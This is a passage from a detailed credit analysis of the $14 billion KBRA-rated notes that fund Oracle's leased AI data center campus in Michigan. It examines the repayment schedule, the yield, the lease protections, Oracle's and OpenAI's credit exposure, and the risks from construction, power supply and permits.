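| 19 | 0.12 | 1.60 | 1.72 | 0 |
| All 19 years | 14.70 | 14.00 | 28.70 | |

Interest comes to $6.3 billion in the first six years and $8.4 billion in the remaining 13. The total of $14.7 billion is slightly more than the principal, which matches The Next Web's account. If the issuer made level payments from the first year, it would pay about $12.7 billion in interest, so waiting six years to start repaying principal adds about $2 billion. If it repaid no principal until 2045, it would pay about $20 billion in interest.

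Principal falls slowly at first because most of each early payment is interest. The issuer takes until year 14, which ends in 2040, to repay half of the $14 billion. On average, a dollar of principal stays outstanding for 14 years.

Other assumptions don't change total interest much. If the notes paid twice a year, as US bonds usually do, total interest would be about $14.5 billion. If payments in the amortization years rose by 2% a year, from $1.56 billion to $1.97 billion, it would be about $15.1 billion.

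KBRA's figures suggest that the payments, the rent or both rise. If the rent were flat and only just covered a $1.72 billion annual payment, it would cover the $1.05 billion due in an interest-only year 1.64 times. Four such years followed by 13 with no margin would give an average debt service coverage ratio of 1.15, close to the 1.14 that KBRA reports. But KBRA gives the notes an investment-grade rating, which would be strange if the issuer had no cushion for 13 years. More likely, the rent increases over time or the first principal payments are small. KBRA's average may also leave out the interest-only years.

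### Refinancing risk and longer exposure to Oracle

The schedule removes the refinancing risk that a five-year loan would have carried. The issuer makes level payments of no more than $1.72 billion a year, with no larger payment at the end. Repayment therefore doesn't depend on investors being willing to finance Oracle or AI data centers in 2045, or on the buildings, by then 17 or 18 years old, having any value.

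In exchange, the noteholders depend on Oracle for much longer than a lender repaid in full in 2031 would. On this schedule, they would still be owed $11.8 billion in spring 2035. Amortization also doesn't protect them if Oracle stops paying rent, since the issuer would then default long before maturity.

The six interest-only years increase the exposure. They help during construction, when there is no rent to repay principal, but KBRA expects the last building to reach substantial completion in January 2028. For about four years after that, the issuer could collect full rent while still owing the whole $14 billion. Unless the indenture requires the surplus to be held back, the owners can take money out before the noteholders have received any principal.

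### Interest before there is rent

The issuer has owed interest on the full $14 billion since the closing on April 30, 2026, unlike a borrower with a construction loan, who owes interest only on the amount drawn so far. Interest for the 21 months from the closing to the end of January 2028 is about $1.84 billion, or 11% of the $16.3 billion in the term sheet.

Borrowing the full $14 billion at once would cost the issuer about $470 million more over the construction period than a construction loan drawn as needed. This assumes that the loan had the same 7.5% rate and that the issuer spent the money evenly over those 21 months. The loan balance would then average $7 billion, and the interest would be about $920 million, half the interest on the notes. With the notes, the issuer could offset part of the extra interest by investing its unspent cash, which would earn about $450 million at 3.7%.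 Banks usually charge a fee on the undrawn part of a loan, which would narrow the difference a little.

In return for that money, the issuer gets a fixed interest rate, and no bank can hold back a later advance if costs overrun or Oracle's credit weakens. Noteholders would normally require a trustee to hold the unspent cash and release it against approved bills. If the Michigan notes work that way, much of the early collateral is cash, and the noteholders' construction risk grows as that cash is spent on unfinished buildings.

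The interest due before rent starts could be lower or higher than $1.84 billion. It would be lower if rent from the first buildings starts before the last one is finished. But KBRA describes a "substantial schedule cushion relative to the expected lease timeline", meaning the leases allow more time than the builder expects to need. If rent starts only when that time is up, the issuer needs a larger reserve for interest even if construction goes well.

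### The yield at issue

A buyer who paid $98.75 for $100 of notes would receive $7.50 a year for six years and then, on the level schedule, about $12.31 a year for 13 years. That is a yield of about 7.65%. PIMCO reportedly paid less, so its yield would be higher. At $97.75, for example, it would be about 7.78%.

Most of the notes' 7.65% rate is what investors charge Oracle for long-term borrowing. Oracle's 4.125% bonds due in 2045 traded at 70.2 cents on the dollar in early April and yielded 6.98%, according to BondbloX, a bond trading platform. The notes paid 67 basis points more, or about $94 million a year on $14 billion.

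The two yields come from dates more than two weeks apart, and Oracle's borrowing costs changed in between. Treasury & Risk (2026) reported that the annual cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years rose on April 28 to about 1.77% of the amount insured, the highest since April 7. Investors were somewhat less worried about Oracle between those dates, so the cost was lower. If Oracle's 2045 bonds also yielded less on April 24, when the notes priced, the gap was wider than 67 basis points.

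The repayment schedules also differ. Oracle repays its whole bond in 2045, while the notes' principal is repaid after 14 years on average. Investors usually accept a lower yield on shorter debt, so an Oracle bond due around 2040 is a fairer comparison. The investors who, according to AI Directory, wanted a yield more than a percentage point above that of Oracle's 2040 bonds apparently made the same comparison. Their choice of bond also modestly supports The Next Web's repayment schedule. The notes met their demand only if the 2040 bonds yielded less than 6.65% that day, which is possible given that the longer bonds yielded 6.98% earlier in the month.

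Oracle's bond traded at 70.2 cents on the dollar, and buyers accept a slightly lower yield on a bond that far below face value because they could normally claim the full dollar if Oracle failed. A new Oracle bond sold near face value would probably have yielded a little more than 6.98%, which would make the premium smaller. Taking all the differences together, 67 basis points is still more likely too low than too high as an estimate of the premium over Oracle's own debt.

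Several risks could account for that premium. Oracle's bondholders already receive interest from a working company, while the noteholders are relying on buildings that Walbridge has yet to finish. The notes are also harder to sell in large amounts because the pool of buyers is limited. PIMCO held most of the issue at the start, so other holders faced the risk that it could lower the price by selling. The call option also reduces holders' gain if yields fall.

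The cash flow cushion is also thin. With coverage of 1.14, a 12% fall in the issuer's cash would leave just enough to pay the noteholders. That margin can absorb small shortfalls, such as an unexpected cost that falls on the landlord, but would help little if Oracle stopped paying altogether.

The noteholders have a claim on the campus, which Oracle's ordinary bondholders lack, and this should reduce the yield they require. The 67-basis-point premium is net of that benefit, so investors were probably charging more than 67 basis points for the risks themselves. One price is not enough to reliably divide that amount among the individual risks.

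As a rough comparison, Meta's bonds for its Louisiana campus pay 6.6%, about a percentage point more than its corporate bonds of similar length, according to a column carried by Advisor Perspectives. PIMCO also obtained guarantees from Meta. The Michigan premium looks small beside Meta's, although much of the difference may come from the imperfect comparison with Oracle's debt. The Michigan buyers still earned about a point more than the Louisiana coupon, mainly because Oracle's own debt already had high yields.

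A bond sale in the same week shows how much the tenant and the length of the loan can affect the yield. Five-year notes totaling $4.59 billion, for a Nevada data center that its developers expect to lease to Nvidia, sold at a yield of 6.74%, Treasury & Risk reported. They were junk bonds, rated below investment grade, yet yielded almost a percentage point less than the Michigan notes. By November, Oracle itself was selling new notes with coupons of 7% to 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026), so a fixed rate of 7.5% no longer looked high for debt that depends on Oracle.

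### What call protection is worth

No public source explains how the call option protects PIMCO's returns. The option's value to each side depends heavily on the price the issuer must pay to use it.

If similar debt yields 6% in spring 2029, the remaining payments on the level schedule would be worth about $111.50 per $100 of face value. Repayment at $100 would cost the noteholders about $1.6 billion in present value, including about $1.15 billion on a $10 billion holding like PIMCO's. The owners would gain the same amount as the noteholders lost, before the costs of the new borrowing.

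If a fixed premium set the repayment price at $103, the noteholders would give up $8.50 per $100 instead of $11.50, and the owners would still save about $1.2 billion.

A "make-whole" provision protects investors much more fully. It sets the repayment price by discounting all remaining payments at the Treasury yield plus a small margin. If Treasury bonds yielded 4% and the margin were half a point, the issuer would have to pay about $125 for notes worth $111.50, so it would not repay early just to save interest. It might still repay early if, for instance, a buyer wanted the campus free of debt and would pay enough to cover the cost.

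A call option can cost noteholders money even if the issuer never uses it, because nobody will pay much more than $100 for a note that the issuer can repay at $100 at any time. PIMCO's paper profit on the Meta debt came from a price above 110, and a call option with weak protection for noteholders would have ruled out a similar gain on the Michigan notes. PIMCO therefore had good reason to want either a make-whole price or a long period in which the issuer could not repay.

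The other investors asked to remove the clause, which suggests that the protection they saw was incomplete. Under a full make-whole provision, early repayment would normally leave them better off, so they would have had little reason to object. The option may have allowed repayment at a lower price after some years or in particular circumstances, or the banks may have improved the terms before the sale. For now the owners have no financial reason to repay early, because by late July the notes traded at around 95 cents on the dollar, probably less than the issuer would have to pay to redeem them.

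## Oracle's lease and guarantee

Once construction ends, Oracle's rent has to cover all the interest and principal on the notes. An Oracle subsidiary rents the campus under four triple-net leases, presumably one for each building, and Oracle Corporation guarantees the leases.

The guarantee lets the issuer demand unpaid rent from the parent, which had revenue of $19.3 billion in the three months to August 31, 2026, according to Oracle (2026). Without it, the issuer could sue the subsidiary, win, and still collect almost nothing if the subsidiary owned little besides the leases.

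The leases are not public. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from KBRA's summary, which focuses on clauses that favor the landlord, because those clauses support the rating. The leases may also contain clauses that favor Oracle.

### Risks that the leases move to Oracle

Oracle's rent starts on a fixed date, so Oracle would have to pay for a hall even if it could not yet use it. Under many leases for unfinished buildings, rent starts when the landlord hands over the space, so a late landlord loses income. If total rent is about $1.96 billion a year and the three computing halls account for equal shares, a six-month delay to one hall would cost Oracle about $330 million in rent that the issuer would otherwise have lost.

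KBRA says the tenant has no right to terminate the lease for late delivery. The fixed date would be much less valuable if Oracle had that right. The issuer still bears the builder's extra costs during a delay.

Events at another Oracle site raise some doubt about how firm such dates are. In September 2026 Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, its delayed campus in New Mexico. Force majeure covers events outside a party's control that excuse it from performing on time. *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) reports that the notice reserved Oracle's right to delay payments but did not cancel the lease. The state land commissioner had rejected part of the project's plans that summer, although Oracle said the project was still on schedule.

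Peck suggests that this kind of leverage should comfort investors in the big technology companies' own bonds. It is bad for investors in project debt, because the rent Oracle withholds is their income. Oracle could withhold rent in Michigan only if a force majeure clause there also postpones the rent date. KBRA's description suggests that no clause does, but the description is short and could easily have left out such an exception.

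Once rent starts, Oracle has limited rights to end a lease and cannot do so just because it has fewer customers than it expected. It therefore bears the risk that demand falls.

Oracle would also have to keep paying rent through most disruptions, because it has few opportunities for abatement, the rent reduction tenants usually get when damage makes a building unusable. The exceptions are probably the destruction of a building and a government taking of the property, since KBRA names both as events that could reduce the cash available for the notes. In either case, the issuer would normally receive insurance money or compensation.

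After final completion, the Michigan landlord has no obligation to maintain any part of the premises, whereas many triple-net leases leave the landlord responsible for the roof and structure. Cooling units and generators will wear out before 2045, and Oracle will have to pay to replace them. Because few expenses can reduce the rent before it reaches the noteholders, a thin cash cushion is easier to accept.

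KBRA also expects the leases to contain no service-level agreements. Such agreements commit a data center landlord to a certain standard of power and cooling, and give the tenant a rent credit if the landlord falls short. Without one, Oracle bears the cost of outages. It would still owe rent during an outage, and could also have to compensate customers if it failed to meet its own service commitments.

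The limits on assignment protect the issuer against a weaker tenant. Oracle needs the landlord's written consent to transfer a lease to another company, unless that company is an Oracle affiliate. Transfers to affiliates should add little risk as long as Oracle Corporation's guarantee continues afterward, which lenders would normally insist on. Oracle can sublet the space without consent, except to an affiliate of the landlord, but a tenant that sublets ordinarily still owes the full rent.

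Lenders also demanded lease changes so that Oracle would have to pay even if it didn't use all the site's capacity, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Bisnow. Bisnow does not say whether Oracle agreed, but the landlord-friendly terms KBRA describes suggest it did.

If Oracle paid only for the share of the 974 megawatts it used, and full use brought in $1.14 for each $1.00 due on the notes, the issuer would fall short whenever Oracle used less than about 854 megawatts. At 600 megawatts, the rent would be about $1.21 billion a year, enough to pay the interest but far too little to repay principal as well.

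Oracle (2026) says in its annual report for the year to May 2026 that it could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space" without the revenue to match if it overestimates demand or a key customer can't pay.

### How much rent the issuer needs

With almost no operating costs, the issuer should have nearly all the rent available to pay debt. KBRA's average DSCR of 1.14 therefore gives a rough estimate of that rent:

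annual rent ≈ DSCR × annual debt payment

Under the level repayment schedule, the issuer owes about $1.72 billion a year while it repays principal. Rent at 1.14 times that amount would be about $1.96 billion a year, leaving the issuer about $240 million a year after debt payments.

This estimate doesn't fit KBRA's coverage ratio of 1.14. Flat rent of $1.96 billion a year would cover the interest 1.87 times in the roughly four interest-only years when Oracle is already paying rent, and coverage would average 1.31 over all 17 years of rent.

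The table shows what happens if the 17 yearly ratios do average 1.14, assuming that the rent rises at a steady rate and that debt payments in the last 13 years rise with it. In the first row, both stay flat.

| Annual rent increase | First year's rent | Coverage in the interest-only years | Coverage in the repayment years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.71 billion | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| 2% | $1.49 billion | 1.42 to 1.51 | 1.04 |
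| 3% | $1.40 billion | 1.33 to 1.45 | 1.06 |
| 5% | $1.21 billion | 1.15 to 1.33 | 1.11 |

The BBB rating makes the case in the first row very unlikely. Even with rent increases of 3% a year, the cushion is only 6% while the issuer repays principal.

Flat rent of $1.96 billion a year would be consistent with KBRA's average if that average excluded the interest-only years. Alternatively, repayment may start when the rent does, in about 2028. Level payments over 17 years would then be $1.48 billion a year, and flat rent of $1.69 billion a year would cover them 1.14 times. That schedule would contradict The Next Web's unsourced report of six interest-only years.

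The rent could also rise sharply when principal payments begin. To keep coverage at 1.14 throughout, it would have to jump from about $1.20 billion to $1.96 billion in a single year, which would be unusual for a lease. The average rent is probably about $1.7 billion to $2 billion a year, and $1.96 billion is a reasonable working figure for the repayment years. At that rate, Oracle would pay about $33 billion over 17 years.

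### Is this lending against the campus or against Oracle?

Under its criteria, KBRA could lower the rating if Oracle's credit weakens. Once the campus is operating, an improvement in Oracle's credit is the only reason KBRA gives for a possible upgrade.

The clauses also make the notes dependent on Oracle. They protect noteholders from most of the risks of a badly run or half-empty campus, but only as long as Oracle pays. The issuer has one tenant and a margin of 14 cents on the dollar, so it is less able to absorb the loss of a tenant than a landlord with many.

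Noteholders depend mainly on Oracle's ability to keep paying for nearly two decades, with the campus as protection if Oracle fails.

### Oracle's commitments and credit ratings

On August 31, 2026, Oracle had $288 billion of commitments under leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). Those were its latest quarterly results as of early December. The commitments were not on its balance sheet and were in addition to $125.3 billion of notes and other borrowings. The $288 billion should include the Michigan leases, since the buildings are unfinished. At about $33 billion, they would be roughly 12% of the total.

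If the future leases last 15 to 19 years on average, they will cost Oracle about $15 billion to $19 billion a year. Oracle reported in June that its operations generated $32.0 billion of cash in the year to May 2026. The new data centers should also bring in revenue, but Oracle will owe the rent whether or not they do.

Oracle already invests more cash than its operations bring in. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $23.7 billion in that fiscal year and minus $5.4 billion in the quarter to August. The quarterly figure included $11.4 billion of customer prepayments, which EconoTimes reports had a significant financing component. Without them, free cash flow would have been minus $16.8 billion. Oracle also sold about $20 billion of stock during the quarter.

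Oracle argues that it can afford all this mainly because it has $664 billion of remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue it has not yet recorded. It expects to record about 13% of that, or $86 billion, within 12 months. The rest depends on Oracle building the capacity and on customers being able to pay for it years from now.

The three largest rating agencies still consider Oracle investment grade.

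| Agency | Rating | Notches above junk | Outlook | Latest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB- | 1 | Stable | Cut from BBB on July 9, 2026 |
| Moody's | Baa2 | 2 | Negative | Affirmed on November 2, 2026 |
| Fitch | BBB | 2 | Stable | Affirmed on November 2, 2026 |

Wisconsin Watch (2026) gives the date of S&P's downgrade, and Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026) gives the outlook. When judging Oracle's debt, S&P added $260 billion for future leases and $13 billion for purchase commitments, mostly for power, according to PPC Land. It also raised its forecast of Oracle's capital spending to $95 billion by 2027, from $60 billion, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*.

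It makes sense to count the Michigan lease as debt because Oracle can barely get out of it and owes rent from a fixed date. In a release on the big technology companies' commitments, KBRA recommends analyzing fixed, debt-like obligations separately from operating commitments and contingent support, and the lease belongs in the first group.

Moody's was more worried than Fitch in November. It thinks the total cost of Oracle's AI buildout, including chips and leased facilities, could exceed $500 billion, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026), a Chinese news summary. Moody's attributed its negative outlook to the scale of the spending, uncertain funding and Oracle's reliance on OpenAI.

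Fitch put more weight on Oracle's cash and securities of over $37 billion and the $20 billion Oracle was about to raise. It expects Oracle's free cash flow to turn clearly positive in the fiscal year ending in May 2029, according to 东方财富网's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026). The last Michigan building is due in January 2028, so Oracle may start paying full rent while it still needs outside money.

Koharki (2026) argues in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* that S&P's rating is too high because the agency's own figures point to junk. Stanciuc (2026) says in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* that bond investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk in July.

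Oracle is much more indebted than its rivals on reported debt alone. Its reported debt of $129.5 billion was about 4.3 times its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), according to an analysis carried by Euronext. The ratios for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were all below 1. A downgrade to junk would not release Oracle from the leases, but it would raise the cost of the borrowing Oracle relies on.

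### The dependence on OpenAI

No published document makes OpenAI liable to the issuer, although the campus exists because of OpenAI. *Kirkland Advises Related Digital on Lease and Financing*, a notice from Related Digital's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, describes the project as being for Oracle, as part of Oracle's partnership with OpenAI, but does not name OpenAI as a party to the lease or the financing.

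If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle could easily cover the Michigan rent itself. The rent of $1.96 billion is about 2% of the $90 billion or more in revenue that Oracle forecasts for the year to May 2027. But OpenAI's failure would affect many Oracle data centers at once. According to The Decoder, OpenAI accounted for about half of the $638 billion in contracted revenue that Oracle had at the end of May. Oracle would lose about $320 billion of expected revenue and still owe rent under the leases it had signed to earn it.

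This is more than a remote possibility because OpenAI's obligations far exceed its revenue. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) put the obligations at over $1 trillion and the revenue at about $20 billion. OpenAI can meet those obligations only if its revenue grows enormously or investors keep providing money.

Oracle would look for other customers, and its chances of finding them would depend on why OpenAI had failed. If OpenAI had lost business to a competitor, that competitor might need the computers. If demand for AI computing had fallen everywhere, Oracle would be competing with other owners of empty data centers. S&P considers Oracle more exposed than Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could use spare capacity for their own work. Oracle says demand for its AI cloud services is still growing faster than supply.

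In its annual report, Oracle warns that its data center leases typically differ from its customer contracts in length and pricing. A customer could leave when its contract ends while Oracle still owes years of rent, and Oracle might be unable to find a replacement on acceptable terms. Prepayments from some customers reduce this risk, but Oracle acknowledges that they can't eliminate it.

### What noteholders could do if Oracle stopped paying

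If Oracle missed its rent, the issuer could draw on any reserves and demand payment from Oracle Corporation under the guarantee. If the money still didn't arrive, the issuer would soon default on the notes. Bond contracts commonly let holders of 25% of an issue demand immediate repayment and let a majority direct the bondholders' trustee. Even with only half of its reported initial position, PIMCO would hold about 36% of the notes, enough under such terms to demand repayment but not to direct the trustee alone.

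The noteholders could then accept a lower rent, or take over the campus and look for another tenant or a buyer. The main risk is that this happens in an Oracle bankruptcy. A solvent Oracle would be unlikely to let it happen, because the issuer could sue for the rent and other lenders would become wary of Oracle.

US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt tenant keep or reject a lease. To keep the lease, Oracle would have to pay what it owed and continue to pay rent, and it would probably do so if the campus earned more than it cost. If Oracle rejected the lease, the law would limit the landlord's claim for future rent to the rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining term, whichever was greater, up to three years' rent. Many courts have applied the same limit when a guarantor goes bankrupt.

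If Oracle went bankrupt in spring 2032, 13 years would be left on the leases and the full $14 billion of notes would be outstanding. The claim for future rent would cover 15 percent of the remaining term, just under two years, and come to about $3.8 billion. If Oracle's unsecured creditors recovered 40 cents on the dollar, the issuer would get about $1.5 billion. Investors holding $14 billion of Oracle's own bonds could claim the full amount and would recover $5.6 billion.

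The noteholders would therefore need about $12.5 billion from the campus to be repaid in full. If a new tenant immediately leased it for 13 years at the full rent of $1.96 billion a year, a buyer who wanted a 10% annual return would pay about $14 billion for that rent. At half the rent, the buyer would pay about $7 billion. The noteholders might instead keep the campus and collect the rent themselves, but half the rent would not cover the $1.05 billion of yearly interest.

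Few companies could lease a campus of this size. A new tenant would have to buy Oracle's machines or bring its own, which could cost roughly $40 billion, based on OpenAI's figures for Stargate. It might also have to retrofit the data halls, since Oracle warns that new technology and customer requirements can make this necessary. And it would have to reach an agreement with Oracle's creditors over the battery storage that Oracle is financing.

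The obvious replacement tenants are the other large cloud companies, which are short of cash themselves. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free operating cash flow for all six of the largest in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. S&P is also watching for overcapacity. A glut of data centers could both bankrupt Oracle and make the campus hard to rent, so the collateral may be worth least when noteholders have to rely on it.

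The site's electricity supply is the best argument for a higher value. Oracle's annual report describes power for data centers as constrained worldwide, and a finished site with a gigawatt connection could save a new tenant years of waiting. If that shortage lasted, a competitor might pay close to the original rent even after Oracle had failed. But if Oracle had failed because OpenAI did, Oracle's other Stargate sites would probably need new tenants too.

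## Construction risk and the BBB rating

Oracle must start paying rent on a fixed date, which protects the noteholders if the buildings are late. This protection is much weaker if the project runs out of money, because Oracle would surely contest paying rent for an unfinished hall where work had stopped. Until the last hall is complete, the noteholders depend on the builder, the budget and the owners as well as on Oracle.

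KBRA calls the construction risk "elevated" because of the project's scale, and warns of delays, trouble getting equipment and a shortage of workers. Related Digital's inexperience adds to the risk.

### The guaranteed price and the contingency

The Detroit company Walbridge Aldinger (usually called Walbridge) manages construction under a guaranteed maximum price contract. In such a contract, the owner pays the builder's actual costs plus a fee, up to a ceiling, and the builder pays any costs above it.

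The ceiling normally rises if the owner changes the design or the builder runs into a problem that the contract assigns to the owner, such as bad ground. It usually excludes equipment the owner buys directly. The Walbridge contract is not public, so its exceptions are unknown, but the equipment risk had shrunk by the time the notes were sold. In its preliminary rating of April 24, KBRA described the owner-supplied equipment as procured and the final orders for fitting out the halls as pending. A week later, the project had placed those orders too. Orders fix most of the prices, though suppliers can still deliver late.

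A guaranteed price also protects the owner only if the builder can afford to cover the overruns. A loss of several hundred million dollars could ruin a private construction company, and the owner would then have to hire another. KBRA estimates that replacing the contractor would cost 7% to 13% of the guaranteed price.

The budget's contingency for unplanned costs could pay for a new contractor, provided that earlier problems had not already used it up. The contingency is about 12.4% of the budget, or about $1.98 billion on a budget of $16 billion. If the budget also includes $1.84 billion of interest before rent starts, about $12.2 billion is left for land, buildings and equipment. Even if Walbridge's guaranteed price covered all of that, the worst replacement cost, 13% of the price, would be about $1.6 billion.

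On the same assumptions, costs could run 16% over plan before the contingency ran out. That is a decent margin for three large single-story buildings full of electrical equipment that the project has already ordered.

### Who pays for an overrun

The next protection after the contingency is a guaranty from The Related Companies, L.P., Related Digital's parent. KBRA describes it in one place as a "limited parent guaranty" during construction and in another as a guaranty "for construction completion". The limit could be a sum of money, a list of covered costs or both. The table uses an illustrative cap of $500 million and includes only the part of an overrun that Walbridge doesn't have to pay. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

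| Overrun | Paid from contingency | Paid under the guaranty | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 1.98 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 1.98 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 5.0 | 1.98 | 0.50 | 2.52 |

The sponsors do not have to pay the amount in the last column unless they have promised more equity. They would probably pay $520 million anyway, because otherwise they could lose the roughly $2.3 billion they have already invested. Paying $2.52 billion would more than double their investment, so they might let the noteholders take the campus instead.

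The noteholders would face a loss only then, and it might not be a large one. They could put up the $2.52 billion themselves to finish halls that Oracle has agreed to rent. At 7.5%, interest on that sum would be about $190 million a year. While the issuer repays principal, about $240 million a year would be left over from the rent, which would cover the interest on the new money but not repay it in full by 2045. The noteholders would therefore lose some of their money in a 41% overrun, but not all of it, as long as Oracle kept paying.

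If a cost overrun coincided with financial trouble at Oracle, investors would have to decide whether to spend billions more on a half-built campus whose only tenant might not pay.

### Who pays for a delay

Suppose the last hall is due in January 2028, its rent starts on July 1, and Walbridge finishes it on October 1. The months between the due date and the start of rent represent the cushion in the leases, although the actual rent dates are not public.

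Site offices, cranes and supervisors might cost $20 million a month, or $180 million over a nine-month delay. Walbridge would pay this if the delay was its fault and the contract made it liable. Otherwise, the money would come from the contingency. The delay would not add to the interest the issuer has to pay before rent starts, because the rent date would stay the same. If first-year rent were $1.7 billion and each hall accounted for a third, Oracle would pay about $142 million in rent for three months when it could not use one of the halls.

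Oracle might refuse to pay rent on a late hall, perhaps by citing a force majeure clause, as it did in New Mexico. Rent on the other two halls would still be about $94 million a month, slightly more than the $87.5 million of monthly interest. The issuer would be in difficulty only if all three halls were late and Oracle withheld all rent. Even then, an unspent contingency could cover the interest for nearly two years, if the indenture allowed that use.

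If construction falls behind schedule, KBRA could downgrade the notes even if rent arrives on time. A downgrade would probably lower the notes' price.

### Progress at the site

The first building is due this month, December 2026. In their last detailed update, on June 1, Oracle (2026) and its partners said that all the buildings were under construction, the first of the three large halls was "nearing completion" and the project was on schedule.

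That first hall was probably further from completion than the phrase implies. More than 700 workers had logged just over 300,000 hours by then, which is about 11 weeks of full-time work for a crew of that size. The 2,500 workers the partners expect to employ would log as many hours in three weeks. The project had placed its last fit-out orders only a month before. The shell was most likely nearly finished, with much of the electrical and cooling work still to come.

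Buck (2026), in *Saline Township Data Center Largest Construction Project in Michigan*, reported on July 8 that more than 2,500 tradespeople were working at the site. That would mean the workforce had more than tripled in five weeks, which is possible as fit-out begins. But the figure matches the sponsors' forecast total for the whole project, so it may not be a headcount.

The completion dates are consistent, with ENR giving the fourth quarter of 2027, KBRA January 2028 and Buck early 2028. If the first hall missed December by a few weeks, the delay would matter little by itself but more as a sign of how fast Walbridge can fit out the other two.

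### Power, permits and opposition

Electricity supply is the most serious open question. DTE Energy, the local utility, is to supply the campus under two contracts that the Michigan Public Service Commission conditionally approved in December 2025. The commission did not hold a contested hearing, in which outsiders could have examined the terms. Dana Nessel, the state's attorney general, appealed on April 17, a week before the notes priced (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Files Appeal of MPSC Approval*, 2026). Environmental groups, which also appealed, argue that the process exposed DTE's customers to nearly $500 million in upfront costs (Davidson, 2026).

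Nessel wants the court to void the MPSC's approval and order a full hearing (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval*, 2026). The two sides were still filing written arguments in August, and no ruling has been reported since.

If Nessel won, DTE would have to defend the contracts in public. The most likely result is tougher terms, such as more collateral or a higher exit fee, but the issuer would not bear them because DTE's contracts are with Green Chile Ventures LLC. A long gap without approved contracts would be worse, because builders normally test a data hall's power and cooling under heavy load before handing it over, and the diesel generators on site can supply only about 1% of the campus's load, according to Planet Detroit (2026). Even then, rent should still start on schedule unless the leases make an exception for missing power, which noteholders would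 want to check.

Mathews (2026), in *AG Files Motion To Reopen "Conditional Approval" Of DTE Data Center Contracts*, reports that Nessel also requested a contested case over six contracts for three battery storage facilities meant to support the supply.

The permits are less worrying. KBRA wrote in April that the project had secured "all key permits", and Planet Detroit confirms that the state issued the air permit on January 13 and the wetlands permit on January 16. Related Digital had taken some risk before that. *Did Whitmer Push Saline Data Center Without Proper Permits?* (Hoffman, 2026), a sharply critical article, published emails in which a project representative accepted that early grading was "at our own risk". The developer alone carried that risk, because the noteholders bought after the state had issued those permits.

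One permit, to release about 20,000 gallons of treated wastewater a day into the Saline River, was still a draft under state review in late summer. In its *Public Comment on Draft NPDES Permit No. MI0060445* (2026), the River Raisin Watershed Council asked on August 24 for stricter limits and a public hearing. Whether the project had "all key permits" therefore depended on whether this one counted as key. If it came late, the owners could presumably haul the water away for a while, since 20,000 gallons is about four tanker trucks a day.

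Local opponents have few ways left to stop construction. *Data center plan moving forward despite zoning change in Saline Township* (ClickOnDetroit, 2026) reported that the township board voted in January 2026 to keep the land zoned for farming, but that developers said they would proceed under the earlier court settlement. A judge then refused to let a resident intervene in that settlement, according to Planet Detroit. *Attorney challenges Saline Township tax break for Oracle's data center* (Meerschaert, 2026) describes a later challenge over Oracle's taxes, which should not affect completion.

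### What BBB means

BBB is an investment-grade rating two notches above junk. It means the agency expects the borrower to pay but thinks bad conditions could weaken its ability to do so. In S&P's long-run records, roughly 3% of companies rated BBB defaulted within ten years, compared with about 10% of those rated BB, the next category down. KBRA uses the same letters, but its record of defaults is much shorter. The stable outlook means KBRA doesn't expect to change the rating soon.

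KBRA bases its rating on the protections during construction, the leases, and rent that covers debt payments 1.14 times on average, assuming no lease renewals. That average was 1.13 in the preliminary rating.

KBRA considers an upgrade unlikely during construction, and afterward only an improvement in Oracle's credit could lead to one. It could downgrade the notes if construction falls behind schedule, a weaker contractor replaces Walbridge, a change in the collateral reduces coverage, or Oracle's credit deteriorates.

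S&P decided in July that Oracle's credit had deteriorated, but there is no sign that KBRA reacted. KBRA's *Project Finance and Infrastructure* page, which lists its publications in the sector, has nothing on the issuer between August 26 and October 30, 2026. Those dates leave out much of the summer and the last five weeks, but a downgrade of a $14 billion bond would have been widely reported.

### Who can buy a bond that only KBRA rates

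KBRA's announcements and the sponsors' April release mention no rating from Moody's, S&P or Fitch. One of those agencies may have given investors a private rating, but KBRA's is the only known public rating.

US insurers need only one rating for a bond, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators set common rules, accepts KBRA's. The rating determines how much capital an insurer must hold against the bond. For a life insurer, the basic charge on a BBB bond is about 1.5% of its value, so $100 million of notes requires about $1.5 million of capital. At BB+, the highest junk rating, the charge is about 3.2%. Taiwan's financial regulator also recognizes KBRA, which matters because Taiwanese life insurers buy a lot of long-dated dollar bonds.

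When a bond has two ratings, US insurers must use the lower one. A second rating could therefore have raised insurers' capital charge but not lowered it, which gave the issuer a reason to get only one.

The main US investment-grade bond indexes, run by Bloomberg and ICE, have traditionally counted only ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. On that basis the notes would not qualify, and funds that copy an index would have no reason to buy them. Active managers can hold bonds outside their index, but often only up to a limit. Exclusion would also benefit holders, because a downgrade to junk would not force index funds to sell.

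### Whether the rating is too generous

The issuer's only income comes from Oracle, so it can hardly be safer than Oracle. Its campus is also unfinished, and its cash cushion is thin. Yet KBRA rates the notes BBB, the same as Fitch's rating of Oracle and, since July, one notch above S&P's. A skeptic would add that issuers choose and pay their rating agencies, and that this one apparently chose only KBRA, which is not one of the big three.

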